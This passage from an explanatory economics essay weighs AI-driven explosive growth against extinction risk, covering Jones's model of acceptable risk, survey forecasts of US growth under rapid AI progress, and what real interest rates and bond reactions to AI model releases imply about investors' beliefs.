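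How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which Jones measures by a number γ. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling someone's consumption halves the benefit of her next dollar. If γ is 2, it cuts the benefit to a quarter.

- With γ at 1, v reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times as high. This takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction.
- With γ at 2, v reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher. This takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

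If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost is 12% of consumption from the start, and people should never switch the AI on.

In a fuller version of the model, people face the whole risk of extinction at once, when they first adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking.

| | γ near 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
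|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, and lives twice as long | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, and lives twice as long | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even a singularity with infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of death. A year of life at today's consumption has a value of 6 in Jones's units, and no amount of consumption can raise that above 7. Once Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth of 2% would bring half of this gain anyway, so the singularity adds only about a thirteenth to the value of the future, which justifies a risk of 7.1%. When γ is 1, the value of a year of life has no upper limit, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death.

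Longer lives change the answer because this ceiling doesn't apply to them. A second century of life is worth about as much as the first, however rich people already are.

The result for longer lives depends heavily on how much weight the future gets. When Jones reduces the discount rate, the acceptable risk for a singularity with γ at 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If lives double in length, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure comes from adding up the well-being of everyone who will ever live. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and the extra people add vastly to the total. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of at most 50%.

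Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk. He leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which also weighs faster growth against extinction, concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety even if utility is logarithmic.

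Jones's formula also shows that the tripling of average income in the 25-year example may not leave people better off on average. With γ at 2, well-being is 6.0 today. After 25 years it is 6.4 with steady growth, 6.9 with the boom and zero after extinction. Weighted by probability, these average about 5.9, slightly less than today. With γ at 1, the average rises to 6.2, which is still below the 6.5 that certain steady growth would bring. Someone with these beliefs could therefore calculate a much higher expected income for the world and still prefer certain 2% growth.

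### What people forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute collected the most detailed forecasts of how AI will affect American growth. Ezra Karger of the Chicago Fed and his co-authors surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026, and published the results in March. They described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47%, and slow progress 39%.

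The median forecast in every group was for GDP growth of about 2.5% a year in 2025–2029. The groups differed more about 2045–2049.

| Group | People in the sample | Median growth forecast, 2045–2049 | Same, if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
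| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 401 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

(Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The last column gives the range that a typical respondent thought 80% likely to contain the truth.)

Karger and his co-authors summarise the experts' forecast under rapid progress as growth of around 4% a year. By the economists' figures, the economy would then be 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. That would be a great change, but nobody used the word "singularity" for the growth of about 4% a year that the United States had between 1951 and 1973.

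The researchers asked for medians, so a forecast of 2.5% doesn't show that someone has ruled out a singularity. The person in the 25-year example would have answered 2%, and the researchers would have counted her among those who expect growth near its trend, even though she sees a 30% chance of a boom or extinction.

This can't explain the forecasts under rapid progress. Respondents had to assume that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030, yet the typical economist still saw only a 10% chance of growth above 7% two decades later. Most economists who answered evidently think that even very capable AI would not cause explosive growth by mid-century. Besides slow adoption, they cited obstacles such as shortages of energy and chips. Karger and his co-authors found that experts disagreed more about what such AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

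The averages may be considerably higher than the medians, but the published figures can't show by how much. When the researchers pooled everyone's probabilities, they counted any growth above 10% as 10%, though some experts had forecast far more. The sample is also unusual, because only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted finished the survey, which took about eight hours.

In July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement warning of a much larger change. According to IBTimes UK's *'AI May Give Us Only a Few Years'*, the statement warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The resulting economic transformation could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. Korinek, one of the organisers, warned against waiting for certainty, because by then it would be too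 late.

The words "may" and "could" make the statement compatible with the survey. An economist can have a median forecast of 2.5% and, without contradicting herself, sign a warning about a transformation she gives a 10% chance. The statement gives no probabilities, however, so readers can't tell from it how many signatories think the transformation is likely.

### Why a coming singularity should raise interest rates

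Forecasts in a survey cost nothing if they are wrong, whereas investors who misjudge the future lose money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore look for expectations about AI in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save. People who expect to be dead have none. Either belief should make savings scarce, so borrowers would have to pay more for them. In the simplest case,

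real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth of consumption

If γ is 1 and impatience is 1%, then 1% growth gives an interest rate of 2%, and 30% growth gives 31%. A risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 5% chance of extinction each year adds about five percentage points to the interest rate.

Chow and his co-authors also tested the link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so they provide few independent cases, but surveys of professional forecasters also supported the link.

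In the January 2023 post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues concluded that because real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, either transformative AI was probably decades away or the markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same evidence, calling the May 2023 real rates of 1.6% over 30 years and 1.2% over one year "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years.

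Low interest rates are much better evidence against near-certainty of a singularity than against a modest chance of one. If everyone shared the beliefs in the 25-year example, with γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, the 25-year real rate would be about 4.3%, compared with 3.0% if everyone were sure of steady growth. The boom and the risk of extinction together add only 1.3 points, because the return on a bond matters most to people in futures where they are still fairly poor. Other influences on interest rates, such as an ageing population, could easily hide a difference of that size.

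### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Chow and his co-authors discuss uncertainty as one of several reasons why explosive growth might not raise interest rates. If AI makes average growth higher but also less predictable, people may save more in case they end up poor. For example, someone who expects AI to enrich the country but take her job has a good reason to save. With γ at 1, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in yearly growth would lower the interest rate by about two points.

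New goods may also keep money valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth meant only more of the same food and clothes, people would soon have little use for another dollar. But if AI offered a drug that added 50 healthy years to life, they might want to save for it now, however rich they expected to be. This argument has the same basis as Trammell's case against GDP, and it applies only to good outcomes, because nobody has a reason to save for new goods after extinction.

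People might also care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. Growth that raised everyone's consumption equally would then leave an extra dollar as valuable as before, so interest rates would not rise.

Rates could rise further if investors compete for control of AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that whoever has more wealth when transformative AI arrives will control more of its labour. In his model, competition for this advantage raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to 10–16%. Actual rates are nowhere near that high, which suggests that few investors are competing in this way, although investors might also doubt that wealth will buy control of AI.

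### What happens to bonds when new AI models appear

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so economists have begun to study how rates move when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, looked at US government bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release made a singularity seem closer, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least three weeks.

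A July 2026 version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 points at some maturities. Andrews and Farboodi compared these movements with those around randomly chosen dates and found that many were unlikely to be due to chance. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner than before.

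In their simplest model, the average release lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be an odd response to good news about AI progress. Bond prices also can't show whether investors became less hopeful or less afraid. Savings would be useless both after extinction ("doom") and in a world with unlimited wealth ("bliss"), so a change in the probability of either affects bond prices in the same way.

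Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations in which investors become more optimistic about growth and yields still fall:

- AI news may shift wealth towards shareholders, and the people who buy safe bonds may expect to lose from it.
- The gains may go to rich people who save most of what they receive, which increases the demand for bonds.
- Faster growth would bring the government more tax revenue and make its debt safer.

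*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* defends the last of these, arguing that anyone who holds government bonds is already betting on productivity growth.

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) ask whether expectations about AI explain why interest rates have risen since 2020. They study the natural rate, which is the real interest rate that should prevail once temporary disturbances have passed. It has risen by about one percentage point, close to the 1.3-point rise in long-term rates that the mixture of beliefs in the 25-year example would cause. But in the three days around each piece of AI news, the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

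These studies suggest that investors take AI seriously enough that it affects the prices of bonds with no direct connection to it. They don't show that investors expect a singularity, and the direction in which prices moved counts against that view.

In May 2026 bond prices implied a real rate of about 2% for the five years from 2031, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*. In the simple formula, that rate allows for an extinction risk of at most about 2% a year, even if investors were perfectly patient and expected no growth. The objections above weaken this calculation, but the rate is still hard to reconcile with most investors being confident of either explosive growth or disaster in the early 2030s.

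### Coherent and incoherent combinations

Beliefs about the future are coherent if the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures add up to no more than 100%. The 70%, 20% and 10% in the example pass this test. Someone who gave 90% to 25 years of steady growth and 30% to a singularity that breaks the trend in that time would fail it. She could give both figures if by "singularity" she meant only an explosion in machine intelligence, which might not change the economy for some time.

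Coherent beliefs can still be badly supported. By the rough rule given earlier, a growth trend this old has a 14% chance of breaking within 25 years. The person in the example puts the chance at 30%, so she needs evidence about AI to justify the difference.

The two expectations are easiest to reconcile when they apply to different periods. Suppose someone thinks that a singularity, if it has not already happened, has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year. She is 97% confident that next year will be ordinary, and gives a 74% chance to ten ordinary years in a row. But she gives only a 47% chance to 25 in a row, so she thinks a singularity within that time is more likely than not. She could correctly forecast normal growth each year until the singularity happened. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's view that the end will come suddenly could forecast in the same way.

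Someone who is 95% sure that a singularity will transform or destroy the economy by 2035 can give at most a 5% chance to growth staying at 2% until 2051. If her pension plan is based on 2% growth until then, she can't call its projection what she expects, whether she means the most likely outcome, the median or the average.

She might still have reasons to pay into the pension. If the singularity brings limitless wealth or kills everyone, her savings won't matter, so she can reasonably plan for the futures in which they will. But if they will matter only under steady growth, each dollar she saves has a one in twenty chance of being useful. She should then save much less than a colleague who is sure that steady growth will continue, as Chow and his co-authors would predict.

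The calculation changes if she thinks a singularity may make the owners of machines rich and leave workers with little. Savings would then matter more than ever, but a pension that pays a fixed income could leave her far behind, and shares in the companies that own the machines would suit that future better. If she says a singularity is nearly certain but has prepared only for 2% growth, she either doesn't fully believe her own forecast or hasn't thought about what it means for her.
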